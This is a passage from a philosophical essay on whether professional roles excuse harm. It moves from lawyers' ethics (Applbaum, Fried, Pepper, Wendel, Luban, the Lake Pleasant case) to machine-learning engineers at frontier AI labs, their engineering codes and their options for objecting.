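Applbaum thinks defenders often fail to establish the premise that the institution produces a good result, because they don't explain how the result comes about or show that the necessary conditions hold. It is hard to see how a misleading advertisement leads to an efficient market. He also rejects the inference from a good result to a permission to harm. A society may gain from having many conflicting opinions, but that gives no one a reason to adopt a false belief or to spread one. The people who design an institution only allow certain harms, whereas the people who work in it do them, and it can be wrong to do what it was right to allow. A legislature may have excellent reasons not to ban smears, but those reasons don't justify the strategist in using them.

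This part of the case depends, as he admits, on his contractualism, the view that a person who imposes a burden on someone owes her a justification she could reasonably accept. He concedes that if morality only required adding up benefits and burdens, there would be no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits equaled its burdens. An engineer who holds that simpler view can set much of his book aside and ask directly whether her work does more good than harm, but her role gives her no special permission on that view either.

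### What competition can permit

The best-developed defence of competitive roles is in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* by the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007), who accepts a good deal of this criticism. He begins with runners. If everyone trains for three hours a day, the less talented have a reason to train for four, and then the talented must do so as well. The most talented runner probably still wins, but everyone is more tired. The runners would be better off agreeing to train less, but spectators want them to compete because they enjoy seeing the limits of human achievement pushed back. Similarly, price competition is unpleasant for sellers, but buyers gain from it, and the rest of society can learn from prices how scarce things are.

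Heath thinks these outside benefits can justify conduct that everyday morality would discourage. A petrol station owner can cut his prices without first asking how he would like it if the station across the street did the same. But competition gives him, at best, "a set of highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations", and they last only as long as the competition benefits other people more than it harms the competitors.

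Without the right rules, competition may not serve the public. In 1994 some Hungarian paprika makers were brightening their product with ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. Others had to do the same to stay competitive, and the result was a nationwide epidemic of lead poisoning. Heath concludes that a business must not profit from market failures, such as buyers' ignorance or the chance to push costs and dangers onto other people. It must also keep to the spirit of the law, behave well when its rivals don't, and not lobby against rules that would correct a market failure, as the oil industry did when it fought the ban on leaded petrol. Pressure from an unscrupulous rival may excuse a company that breaks these rules, but in his view it never makes the breach permissible.

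Heath himself expects that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from meeting all of these conditions soon. Critics such as Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubt that his approach, which takes its standards from perfect competition, applies to real markets at all. If they are right, it would be hard to use his argument to excuse anything a real lab does.

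Much of what frontier labs do to one another would be permissible even if roles could not create permissions to harm. When a lab cuts its prices or releases a better coding tool, customers gain, and the losers are mostly rival companies and their investors, who chose to take part and can usually bear the loss. The Business Ethics Blog similarly says that society tolerates violent sports as long as the players benefit and no bystanders get hurt.

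The engineer is worried about harm to people outside the competition. The cyberattack on Hugging Face that Nolan described harmed a company that had no part in the test, and no customer gained from it. If a lab shortens its safety testing to release a model before a rival does, it saves time by leaving strangers with more of the risk. By Heath's standard, that is like saving money on pollution controls, and it puts pressure on other labs to do the same. The worst outcomes the engineer has in mind would also kill people, who could not be compensated afterwards, whereas a runner who loses a race can enter again the next year.

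Better rules might change this conclusion. If regulators reliably stopped dangerous training runs at any lab, the labs could compete hard within those limits and the public might be much better off. A lab that campaigned for such rules would have a stronger claim to Heath's exemption than one that opposed them. But the exemption requires the rules to be in force, and Coxon recalled colleagues who no longer expected regulation to come in time.

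It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover engineers. Heath separates dealings in the market, where firms may act as opponents, from dealings inside a firm, where people are supposed to cooperate and owe one another more restraint. He observes that management and law students read *The Art of War* and engineers don't, because engineers aren't preparing for adversarial roles. A manager may withhold his best price when bargaining with a supplier, but an engineer who withholds her doubts about a model from colleagues can't say that competition required it, since they are on her own side. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* criticises Heath for presenting his theory as one about managers, on the grounds that markets won't become efficient if everyone else exploits market failures. Accepting that objection would extend his restrictions to more people, including engineers.

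### The exceptions, and what is left for the engineer

Applbaum qualifies his conclusion with the word "ordinarily" because he allows exceptions. Besides fair play, he accepts that even violating a person can be permissible if those affected could reasonably accept it. They might do so, for example, when the restriction against it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, or when following the restriction leads to more of what it forbids. He thinks adversary professions typically don't meet these conditions, but he doesn't rule it out.

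A careful lab might appeal to the exception for self-defeating restrictions. Its leaders could argue that if they held back, a less careful company would do the same damage on a larger scale. Applbaum distinguishes this from the plea that someone else will do it anyway, which may be true but justifies little. To make the better argument, the lab would need evidence that its participation reduces the danger rather than just adding one more company to the race. Even then, as with any argument about competitors, the permission wouldn't come from anyone's role.

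His case is also weaker against the engineer than against the litigators he mostly has in mind. He defines violating a person as denying or damaging that person's capacity for moral agency, and his usual examples are deception, coercion and violence. The Dalkon Shield lawyers intended to humiliate the women, so they could not excuse the humiliation as a side effect of a good legal system. If a criminal uses the engineer's model to shut down a hospital, the harm is a side effect of her work, and another person chose to inflict it. She still exposes people to a risk, and they can ask her why. But she may have good answers that the lawyers didn't have, about how small the risk is, what people stand to gain and who can stop the harm.

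Those answers would be about what her lab actually does, and this seems to be the part of Applbaum's view that holds up against the replies. An institution can't make harm permissible by putting it in a job description, but it can sometimes do so by changing the facts, for instance by getting people's consent or keeping the danger away from those who never gave it. Institutions still matter, since no private citizen, however careful, could give a thief a fair trial, and so imprisonment may be permissible only when a court imposes it. The engineer would have to show that her lab gives the people at risk some comparable protection before the harm can reach them.

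## Why lawyers are said not to answer for their clients' ends

Many lawyers would tell Applbaum that he is asking the wrong person for a justification. If a lawyer uses legal means to get a client something the client has a legal right to, they would say, anyone who objects should take it up with the client or with whoever makes the law. In *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, the legal scholar Stephen Gillers asks whether a lawyer's conduct could still be immoral under a coherent moral theory if the legal system is just, the client's goal is lawful and the lawyer uses only legal means.

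### Three principles and a short rule

The modern argument began in the United States in the 1970s. Luban and Wendel recall that the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War had by then led many people to distrust institutions. In 1978 the law professor Murray Schwartz wrote, in a passage Stier quotes in *Legal Ethics*, that a lawyer acting as an advocate is "neither legally, professionally, nor morally accountable" for the means she uses or the ends she achieves. This principle of nonaccountability became one part of what philosophers call the standard conception of the lawyer's role.

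In *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, Wendel (2025) names partisanship and neutrality as the other two parts. A partisan lawyer pursues her client's objectives zealously, however much this harms other people. A neutral lawyer doesn't let moral doubts about those objectives hold her back. Nonaccountability then protects her from moral criticism for acting in these ways. On this account, the protection covers advice and business deals as well as court cases, although Schwartz wrote only about advocates.

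A lawyer could accept partisanship and neutrality and still reject nonaccountability. She would work as hard for a client she despised as for one she admired, but she would agree that others may ask her why and that she might not have a good answer.

Defenders of nonaccountability often cite the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(b), under which representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's political, economic, social or moral views or activities. The official comment, which the D.C. Bar publishes with its version of the rule, makes the same point about clients with controversial causes. Luban reads the rule as a statement of the standard conception, but its text is narrower. It denies that a lawyer approves of what her client does and leaves open whether she was right to help. Similarly, someone who rents a hall to a racist group doesn't thereby endorse racism, but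 his neighbours can still ask why he rented it to them. The Nebraska Judicial Branch prints the rule's wording in an explanatory note on the scope of its rules, which seems suitable because the wording neither requires nor forbids anything.

Other rules let lawyers act on their consciences to some extent. In *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (2006), Wendel points out that American lawyers can turn down any client unless a court appoints them, and can ask to be excused from an appointment if they find the cause repugnant. They may even withdraw midway, though it harms the client somewhat, if the client insists on doing something they find repugnant. Stier concludes that the standard conception isn't standard, and that its critics have read the profession's rules as unfavorably as possible. Wendel thinks the conception describes quite accurately how lawyers deal with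 morally troubling cases. Both could be right if the rules permit lawyers to consult their consciences but many lawyers talk as though the rules didn't.

### The lawyer as a friend

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, offered a defence in 1976 that starts from ordinary life. People may spend a Saturday helping a friend move house even when strangers need help more. "Justice is not all," Fried wrote (quoted in Kennedy, 2025, *Kennedy Tribute for Fried*), and we may reserve part of our concern for whomever we like. He saw a lawyer as a "special-purpose friend", who takes on the client's interests as her own within the limits of a legal problem. She may favour him over more deserving people as long as she doesn't violate anyone's rights. If the law then produces an unjust result, Fried held that the wrong is the institution's, not hers.

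Critics attacked Fried's analogy between lawyers and friends. Luban and Wendel report that William Simon said Fried had defined prostitution, since the lawyer takes money for her friendship. Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff said that Fried's lawyer resembles a friend only because Fried had described friends as if they were lawyers. The philosopher Susan Wolf made what may be the most damaging objection, that someone who adopts a friend's aims as her own becomes responsible for them.

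Still, the analogy between lawyers and friends isn't silly. Luban has watched law students who represent asylum seekers and victims of domestic violence become so involved in their clients' lives that their teachers had to warn them to keep some distance. Friendship could well explain why such a student may give all her time to one client when others have stronger claims to it, but not why the client's opponent should suffer as a result. For example, a person may lend a friend money for the rent, but she may not help him cheat his landlord.

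To excuse harm to the client's opponent, Fried needs his further claim that the wrong is institutional, which doesn't depend on comparing lawyers to friends. This claim transfers responsibility from the lawyer to the legal system. But a legal system can't feel shame, so in practice the responsibility has to pass to the people who could change it, such as legislators and judges. Lawyers also have considerable influence over the system, so some of the responsibility may return to them.

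### Access to the law

In *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, Pepper (1986) defends the standard conception by appealing to autonomy, equality and diversity rather than affection, and concludes that the amoral role is itself morally good. The law lets people make wills, start companies and enforce promises, but it is too complicated for most of them to use without help. A lawyer who refuses on moral grounds to help with something legal therefore denies her client something the law offers everyone.

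According to Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, Pepper feared an "oligarchy of lawyers" because legislatures, courts and agencies answer to the public in various ways, whereas private lawyers don't. If lawyers acted on their consciences, they would be adding restrictions that no public body had adopted, and people with money or connections would find a way around them. In Warner's example, a lawyer who won't help a client use a tax loophole is putting her own judgment in place of Congress's, but she can refuse to help a client hire a killer, because that is a crime.

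This argument is more persuasive in some cases than in others. Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, asked in 1975 whether a lawyer should refuse to draft a will for a woman who wanted to disinherit her children for opposing the Vietnam War. Pepper's argument seems right here. The money is hers, and a lawyer who won't write the will because he dislikes her politics is meddling. Wasserstrom also asked about a client who wanted to set up a company to make and promote cigarettes. That client is exercising his autonomy too, but other people will get cancer. Congress hasn't banned cigarettes, but that is weak evidence that selling them is all right, since legislatures leave harmful things legal for many reasons, including pressure from the companies that sell them.

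Luban and Wendel add that the argument from autonomy is weaker when the client is an organisation. People usually value autonomy because choosing one's own ends is part of human dignity. A corporation has no dignity, and although its directors do, they aren't the lawyer's client. Luban once proposed abolishing the confidentiality privilege for corporate clients for this reason. He thought this was among the strongest arguments in his book and was surprised that nobody criticised it.

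Luban's first reply to Pepper, *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), takes its title from the Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men stop a war. People who want to do something legal but nasty often find that others won't help: a printer turns down the leaflet, or a friend won't lend the van. Luban treats such refusals as an ordinary informal obstacle, and he sees no reason why lawyers alone should have to give up the option of refusing. Pepper, in *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban* (1986), denied that respecting a client's autonomy means treating him as cut off from everyone else. He could also say that lawyers are harder to do without than printers, because someone whom every printer refuses may buy a machine and print the leaflet himself, but he can't grant himself a licence to practise law.

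The worry about rationing is therefore most serious where lawyers are scarce or share the same prejudices. In a big city, a client with money who is turned away by one firm will usually find another. Clients without money are turned away all the time, and Warner finds this economic oligarchy more troubling than a moral one. It would be odd to worry much more about lawyers who refuse clients on grounds of conscience than about those who refuse clients who can't pay. Pepper considered the objection about inequality, but an argument for equal access to law seems to support free legal help for the poor at least as strongly as amoral help for the rich.

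Pepper also raised a serious problem for his own view. On that view, the lawyer imposes no moral limits, so the law has to supply them. But American law schools teach that law is often indeterminate and open to manipulation, and many lawyers come to see the penalty for breaking a rule as the price of doing so. Suppose a factory owner asks whether he must obey a limit on what he puts in the river. A lawyer with this outlook may tell him how large the fine is and how rarely inspectors come. She has given him access to the law, in a sense, but has also helped him ignore it. Pepper's most promising remedy was a moral dialogue between lawyer and client about the plan, which might help if the client is willing to listen.

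### Law as a way of living with disagreement

Wendel's defence relies more on the law itself. As he and Luban explain it, people in a free society disagree, often reasonably, about what is good and just. Some think a manufacturer should pay for almost any injury its product causes, while others would leave more of the risk with buyers. Everyone needs to know which rule applies, or companies will make fewer useful products and medical devices. A political process settles the matter for now, and even those who lost have reason to go along with the result. If lawyers then refuse to help clients whose aims they think immoral, they reopen a question the law had settled. Lawyers should normally treat the settlement as what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

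Wendel holds a view like Pepper's but expects more of lawyers. He wants them to be loyal to the law and to serve their clients' legal entitlements, which may be much less than the clients want. He quotes a comic story told about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. A company has a dog but needs a duck for its financial statements, and the accounting rules define a duck as having yellow feet, a white covering and an orange beak. The company paints the dog and sticks a beak on it, and the accountants agree that it is a duck. On Wendel's view, a lawyer who helps with such a disguise has no defence, because she is undermining the institution she would appeal to. He says much the same of the government lawyers who approved torture by the CIA after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they told their client what it wanted to hear when their job was to say what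 the law required.

In 2006 Wendel thought that lawyers' moral discretion should be narrow, "to a degree that would be intolerable in ordinary moral life". He kept some of it as a safety valve, partly because a profession with none might attract only insensitive people. He also criticised Monroe Freedman, a leading defender of zealous advocacy, as inconsistent. Freedman had publicly challenged the lawyer Michael Tigar to justify representing John Demjanjuk, who was accused of being the concentration camp guard known as Ivan the Terrible. Yet Freedman believed that once a lawyer has taken a case, nobody may criticise her morally for lawful tactics. Wendel replied that if the value of the legal system answers moral objections to the tactics, it should also answer objections to the choice of client.

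Freedman's distinction has some merit, because a client who already has a lawyer is relying on her and a stranger in the waiting room isn't. Unlike American lawyers, who choose their clients, English barristers have a "cab-rank" rule that requires them to take clients in turn, like taxis. The rule has so many exceptions that many people think barristers mostly ignore it, but when it does bind them, they have a good answer to anyone who judges them by their clients.

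Luban thinks that defenders of this kind exaggerate moral disagreement. He points out that many legal conflicts arise because both sides want the same thing, such as a company or custody of a child. People also widely agree that pain, homelessness and the loss of a family are bad. Luban doubts that the executives behind the Dalkon Shield questions had an unusual moral code that permitted humiliating injured women. They probably knew the tactic was ugly and wanted to win. In *Misplaced Fidelity*, his later review of a book by Wendel, he calls the whole approach complacent.

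This seems a good reply where the client has no moral view of his own. It works less well for an example from the legal scholar Katherine Kruse, in which a lesbian couple who want to adopt a child go to a lawyer who thinks same-sex parenting is wrong. Luban admits that the case is a problem. If every lawyer in the area agreed with this one, the couple would lose a right the law gives them, and a lawyer who reads Luban's work is as likely to object to same-sex parenting as to the Dalkon Shield questions.

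### The buried bodies at Lake Pleasant

The defenders' best example is the Lake Pleasant case, also called the buried bodies case, in which Robert Garrow's lawyers kept silent about the two bodies. If defence lawyers could decide for themselves which secrets were too terrible to keep, people accused of the worst crimes would be the first to lose the chance to speak freely to counsel.

All the main defences apply here, although Fried's is rather strained because friendship is an odd word for what Armani and Belge felt they owed Garrow. Pepper can say that Garrow needed a lawyer to make any use of his legal rights. Wendel can say that the confidentiality rule is part of the settlement, and that a lawyer who drops it when she is horrified departs from what the public agreed. Even Luban, who attacks the standard conception, approves of the two lawyers' silence.

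The agreement depends largely on the victims being dead. Pepper discusses the same case, and his notes cite scholars who would let a lawyer keep quiet about a body but have him speak up if the victim were still alive. Freedman himself drafted a proposed code for American trial lawyers with an optional clause allowing disclosure to save a living victim, but the commission in charge did not approve the clause. If one of Garrow's victims had been lying injured in the woods, few people would have accepted "he is my client" as a reason to leave her there.

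The case supports a strong role permission, but it isn't clear that it supports nonaccountability, which implies that Armani didn't need to justify his silence. A parent who asked him how he could let the search go on would have been asking a fair question, and he had an excellent answer about what would happen to accused people if lawyers revealed their clients' secrets.

### What the role does to the lawyer

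Wasserstrom's 1975 article began the modern attack, and much of it concerned the lawyer's own character. In his account, a professional role often makes it appropriate to set aside moral considerations that would otherwise be decisive. He feared that this makes a lawyer "at best systematically amoral" in her dealings with everyone except her client. It also gives her a simpler moral world than other people have, because she has one person to look after and rules for how to do it. Wasserstrom thought lawyers found this comfortable, though Pepper says many of his own students were quite uncomfortable at the prospect of living that way.

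According to Luban and Wendel, Wasserstrom didn't claim to have settled the question. He knew that loyalty to particular people is found throughout morality, and that nobody would admire a parent who gave her own children no more attention than other people's. He found it hard to explain which loyalties may override other people's interests, and how far.

He also complained that lawyers dominate their clients and treat them impersonally. Stier finds it ironic that he made both complaints, because she argues that lawyers will become more paternalistic if they have to approve of their clients' aims. She has a point, at least about clients who are poor or frightened and have no other lawyer to go to. But a large company can ignore its lawyer's moral opinions or hire someone else.

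The philosopher Gerald Postema argued in 1980 that the standard conception makes it impossible to lead an integrated life as a lawyer. As Wendel explains his view, a lawyer can deal with the conflict between her role and her morality by identifying with the role or by detaching herself from it. If she identifies with it completely, she has no standpoint from which to object. If she detaches herself, she still does the work but regards the consequences as the institution's problem. Wendel finds detachment "troubling and scary" because she has stopped acting as a moral agent in the place where she may do the most harm.

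A defender could reply that some detachment is a professional skill. Luban and Wendel mention the comparison with emergency medicine, where a doctor in constant anguish over her patients would soon be useless to them. But the doctor detaches to serve her patient's good, and she will still say that the patient's recovery matters and that she is responsible for her part in it. A lawyer whose detachment lets her stop thinking about the people on the other side is doing something different, even if it feels the same.

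Simon attacked the institution more directly, in a hundred-page article of 1978 that examined the main justifications of the standard conception and rejected them all. He added that lawyers surround the law with technicalities and then replace the client's understanding of his problem with their own. At that time he wanted to abolish much of the professional role and let a lawyer's personal convictions help decide how far she would go for a client. *The Practice of Justice* (1998) instead kept the role but held that a lawyer should do what seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. By justice Simon meant, roughly, the legal merits, including the purposes behind the rules. His lawyer would therefore refuse on legal grounds to help paint the dog.

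This lets Simon answer people who fear that lawyers will impose their private values. The drawback is that when the law plainly favors a cruel client, the legal merits may give the lawyer no reason to stop, while Luban's view would still allow the lawyer to stop.

### Moral activism

Luban calls his alternative moral activism. On this view, a lawyer keeps her ordinary moral obligations, so she is answerable for what she does for her clients and for the outcomes she helps them reach. Before she takes on a client, she has to ask whether she should help this person do this thing. Luban thinks the question is usually easy, because the great majority of legal work involves no conflict between ordinary morality and the lawyer's role.

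If she takes the case and then finds the client's aim or tactics objectionable, she should tell him so and try to change his mind. This is a fairly old idea of what lawyers do. Elihu Root, who represented some of the robber barons of the nineteenth century, supposedly said that half of a decent lawyer's practice was telling would-be clients that they were "damned fools and should stop". (He also said that clients want to hear how to do what they want, and that it is the lawyer's business to tell them. Given who his clients were, Luban and Wendel suspect that this was closer to his practice.)

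A lawyer who challenges a client may have more influence than one would expect. Luban cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give what they believed were severe electric shocks to a stranger. About 63 per cent obeyed to the end. When Milgram paired subjects with a teammate who went along without complaint, 90 per cent obeyed, and when the teammate refused, only 10 per cent did. Luban infers that clients may also judge what is right by how the people around them act, so a lawyer who stays silent may help a bad plan along and one who objects may stop it. The comparison is imperfect, because an executive with millions of dollars at stake has more to gain from carrying on than a laboratory volunteer does. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that a lawyer's silence is neutral.

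If the client won't listen, the lawyer must decide how far to go. Luban thinks there is a presumption in favour of the profession's rules, even when she disagrees with them, because by holding herself out as a lawyer she has led people to rely on her. Only a serious wrong can overcome this presumption. When one does, she may have to refuse a tactic, withdraw, or in an extreme case break a professional rule and accept the consequences. A lawyer who turns a client away can also use her skills elsewhere, and Luban defends lawyers who try to change unjust laws by lobbying or by bringing large cases on behalf of the poor.

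Defenders of the standard conception have asked whose morality the lawyer is supposed to use. Norman Spaulding, a law professor, recommends a "morally humble" role in which lawyers don't judge their clients. Luban agrees that lawyers should be humble about what they know. A lawyer who learns that reasonable people disagree with her should think again, and perhaps ask someone else. But once she has thought it through, the alternative to acting on her own view is acting on the client's, which is just as likely to be mistaken. He compares her to a jury in a very close civil case. If the jury decides for the plaintiff, it should award full damages rather than reduce them because of its doubts.

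The comparison helps less than Luban thinks. Jurors have the authority to decide the case and do so together after hearing both sides, while the lawyer is alone and has usually heard only one. Luban's argument does show that disagreement gives the lawyer no reason to prefer the client's judgment to her own, but it doesn't answer Wendel, who wants her to defer to the law, not the client. Luban's best answer to Wendel is that the law often permits a cruel choice without recommending it, as when a judge allows the Dalkon Shield questions but doesn't tell anybody to ask them.

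The demand for constant vigilance may also be unrealistic. Wendel and the legal scholar Alice Woolley argued in 2010 that moral activists ask lawyers for character traits that few people have, and that a lawyer who had them would be a misfit in a firm where people work in teams. They may be right, but a colleague who objects only once or twice in a career, over a grave matter, needn't be a misfit.

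### Cravath, Credit Suisse and the place of regret

By 2024 Wendel had moved some way towards his critics. In *Canceling Lawyers* he rejects the principle of nonaccountability and says that lawyers must answer to other people for the clients they represent. He still believes in the rule of law as a way for people who disagree to live together, and he still thinks lawyers can often justify working for unpopular clients, but he no longer thinks this frees them from having to do so. By accountability he means owing others a justification they could accept, and a lawyer who has one isn't a wrongdoer. She needn't give it aloud, since she may have to keep her client's confidences, but she should have worked out what it would be.

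He opens with a case from 1997, in which the Swiss bank Credit Suisse asked the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore for strategic advice. The bank had helped launder gold that Nazi Germany had looted, some of it from Holocaust victims, and the advice was about its part in this. Twelve associates, lawyers who aren't yet partners, objected in a memo to the partners. They said the firm could not represent the bank and also do "the justice we are all obliged to do" to the victims and survivors. They suspected the bank mainly wanted to limit the damage from the scandal. The memo leaked, and newspapers reported a great deal of soul-searching and some anger inside the firm.

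The associates didn't accuse Cravath of planning to break the law or any professional rule, so on the standard conception they had nothing to complain about, and the partners could have answered them briefly. Wendel takes the long argument inside the firm as a sign that thoughtful lawyers don't really believe in nonaccountability. The argument is some evidence of that, although the partners may also have been thinking about the firm's reputation. A similar protest led another firm, Covington & Burling, to reconsider its work for South African Airways under apartheid.

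It is harder to say whether the associates were right about the case. The bank's chairman had proposed that three banks pay 70 million dollars into a fund for Holocaust victims, and a lawyer who took Luban's advice might have accepted the client to press for more. Later events did bear out the associates' suspicions of the banks. After a settlement, a federal judge found that the banks had filed "frivolous and offensive" objections to how the money would be distributed. Cravath wasn't representing any of them by then, so this doesn't show that the firm would have gone along with the objections.

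The bank had a much weaker claim to Cravath's help than Garrow had to his lawyers'. The bank faced no prison sentence and could presumably have hired many other good firms. The people it had wronged, or their families, were still waiting for their money, so a lawyer who helped the bank pay less would have added to the harm.

Wendel's distinction also helps with the case of Ronald Sullivan, the Harvard law professor who joined the defence of Harvey Weinstein, the film producer later convicted of sex offences. Sullivan told students that unpopular defendants especially need a fair process. Wendel thinks this didn't address their concern, because people already knew that everyone deserves a lawyer and wanted to know why Sullivan, a civil rights lawyer and champion of the underdog, had chosen this client. Harvard didn't renew his position as dean of a student residence, which Warner regards as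 a punishment for doing what lawyers ought to do. One can agree with both Wendel and Warner, because the students were entitled to ask, but it doesn't follow that Harvard should have removed him because they disliked the answer.

Even a lawyer whose actions are completely justified may have reason to feel bad about them. Wendel borrows the idea of a moral remainder from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It is a judgment about how a person should feel about what she did, not about whether she should have acted differently. Wendel thinks something is wrong with a lawyer who rightly uses harsh tactics for a client and sleeps soundly that night.

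Regret is a small burden on the lawyer and does nothing for the person she has hurt, and she could come to treat it as permission to carry on. Wendel admits that feeling bad doesn't achieve much alone. He hopes that it will push lawyers to reform bad institutions and make them slower to do harm, and he and Luban argue elsewhere that only someone who hates doing wrong when it is necessary will reliably avoid it when it isn't. They offer no evidence for this psychological claim, but it is plausible enough. Regret also reminds the lawyer that she owes the injured person something. Armani was right to keep Garrow's secret, but he could still have owed the parents an explanation once he was free to give it.

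## Whether machine-learning engineers can use the lawyers' defence

Armani kept silent to protect his client Garrow's right to a defence. The pretraining engineer would find it hard to name a person she serves or a right she protects, because she works for a company that wants a better model, and nobody has a right to one in the way that Garrow had a right to a defence. But the lawyers' defence also rests on other features of legal work, and an engineer's job might share enough of them for part of the defence to apply.

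### Clients, opponents and judges

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine and found that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, whose interests normally come first and whom a doctor may have to defend against her own hospital. This difference matters for a comparison with law too. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees in the private sector owe their main duties to shareholders. Anthropic's public benefit purpose changes this somewhat, because its directors have a stated aim besides profit. But humanity in general can't give an engineer instructions or complain about her work, as a client can.

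A machine-learning engineer's closest equivalent to a client is the customer, so Pepper's argument about access partly applies. Suppose a post-training engineer quietly teaches a model to refuse lawful requests he dislikes, such as help with a leaflet for a party he opposes. He would be doing what Pepper feared lawyers would do, but to far more people. That is a good reason for engineers to show restraint when deciding what a model will refuse. It doesn't help the pretraining engineer, because no customer loses access to anything the law offers if she declines to make the next model more capable.

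A trial lawyer can justify being one-sided partly because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge listens to both. This defence is weaker in the many American civil cases where the other side can't afford a lawyer. The people a model might hurt have no advocate of their own inside the lab. Safety teams and outside evaluators do part of that job, since they look for what could go wrong and can argue for delay. But a safety team has the same employer as the engineer, and the executives who hear its arguments have a large financial stake in the outcome, which would disqualify a judge.

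In these respects an engineer is more like a lawyer who puts together business deals than one who argues in court. Schwartz claimed nonaccountability only for advocates, so even the lawyers most like engineers have a doubtful claim to it.

An engineer also has less independence than most lawyers in private practice, who have several clients and can drop one. Her single employer sets her tasks, judges her performance and may pay her partly in shares. In-house lawyers have a similar problem. But engineers at frontier labs can leave more easily than most employees. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), people who quit one top lab for another usually collect a huge bonus. An engineer with offers like that can't easily claim that she had no choice.

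Finally, a lawyer may not help a client commit a crime or a fraud, and the client can't change that rule. Engineers must also obey the criminal law, but many of the other limits on their work come from company policy, which the company can rewrite. In 2018 Google published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 it removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Google could then ask an engineer who had joined because of the list to do work the list had ruled out.

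### What the engineers' codes require

Lawyers must follow a code that courts and bar authorities enforce, and they can lose their licences for breaking it. Computing also has codes, and the best known come from two professional associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). These codes give the builder's claim little support.

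The ACM's code (2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration". The IEEE code also requires engineers to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). An advocate could hardly work under either rule, because her job is to put one client first.

ACM comes close to addressing the builder's claim directly. It warns its members that well-intended actions, "including those that accomplish assigned duties", may lead to harm, and that those responsible must then undo or reduce the harm as far as they can. Members must report signs of danger in a system, and if their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle. Careless reporting can also do harm, so members should assess the situation first. They should normally keep an employer's secrets, but they may tell the appropriate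 authorities about a secret that is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Garrow's lawyers, by contrast, had to keep his secret even though it was evidence of two murders.

A defender of the builder's claim could find some support in what ACM wrote about machine learning. ACM asks for extraordinary care with such systems, and for frequent reassessment when nobody can reliably predict the risks. Xconomy reported that ACM's code also says companies and their staff should not market some products whose ill effects they can't reduce. Since this is a limit on marketing, an engineer might argue that she respects it as long as someone else holds the dangerous model back. She would still have to tell that person what she knows, because ACM expects members to fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate people.

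The ACM and IEEE codes are weakly enforced. ACM applies its enforcement procedure to its own members and relies on people to submit complaints. Mittelstadt pointed out that neither body has a formal sanction beyond expulsion, and that an expelled engineer can usually go on working because she needs no licence. Engineers who never joined can't be expelled. He also cited a study in which the ACM code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A second source he cited, a review of research on codes in general, found that codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

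A code may still help an engineer who already wants to refuse harmful work. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer's reaction to the ACM code: "Now I know what to tell my boss". Better enforcement wouldn't bring engineers closer to the lawyers' defence, because if ACM could take away licences, it would presumably take them from people who ignored a danger they considered someone else's responsibility.

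Some of what Mittelstadt found missing in 2019 has since begun to appear. He thought AI developers had no shared account of what a good developer does. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, so many of them now agree on at least that question. Mittelstadt also complained that nobody had proven methods for turning principles into practice. Labs now have written safety procedures, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, although having them doesn't prove that they work. His proposal to license the developers of high-risk systems has made much less progress, and an engineer still needs no licence to train a frontier model.

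### A permission that lawyers lack

A defender might argue that engineering differs from law in ways that give engineers more freedom. A lawyer who asks an injured woman a humiliating question harms her immediately, whereas a new model usually goes through testing before customers get it, so other people have time to stop it. This can reduce the engineer's responsibility if those people are able and willing to act and the model can't do serious damage during the tests.

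A general-purpose model also has many uses, most of them harmless or good, and its makers can't foresee them all. Mittelstadt observed that often no single person fully understands such a system or can trace a problem back to one decision. An engineer who had no reason to expect a particular harm may therefore be blameless. But anyone can plead ignorance, whatever their job, and it doesn't help an engineer who already suspects the danger. The Dalkon Shield lawyers had to deal with the women they were humiliating, while an engineer may never meet the people a model harms. Mittelstadt saw a risk in this distance too, because research suggests that professionals behave worse when they are far from their potential victims.

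An engineer is freer than a lawyer to quit. Armani could not have quit during Garrow's case without harming Garrow, and a lawyer who withdraws generally still has to keep the client's confidences. If an engineer resigns, her colleagues may have to finish a training run without her, but she does not leave a client facing prison without a defence. She may also explain publicly why she left, as long as she keeps any legitimate secrets she is still bound to keep. This freedom makes it harder for her to claim that her role required the work.

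### What moral activism would ask of an engineer

Like Luban's activist lawyer, an engineer can ask whether she should help at all. But a pretraining run has no single purpose for her to approve or reject, so she would have to ask whether she trusts her company with a more capable model, who could stop its release, and what evidence would lead them to stop it.

If the answers worried her, she would tell her manager and perhaps write to the people who make the decisions. Luban's reading of Milgram suggests that objecting could have more effect than she expects, since one colleague who objects may make it easier for others to do the same. If arguing failed, she could ask for different work or refuse a particular task. She would leave later, when the whole project seemed wrong or her objections no longer had any effect. She might speak publicly after that, or earlier if the danger was serious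 and nobody inside would listen.

A presumption like Luban's in favour of professional rules applies to engineers too, because their colleagues rely on them, for instance to keep technical secrets that a rival or a criminal could use. The ACM also tells its members to try existing channels before they break a rule, and to accept responsibility if they do. An engineer needn't resign over every doubt, but she can't dismiss a serious one by saying that the decision is someone else's.

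### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

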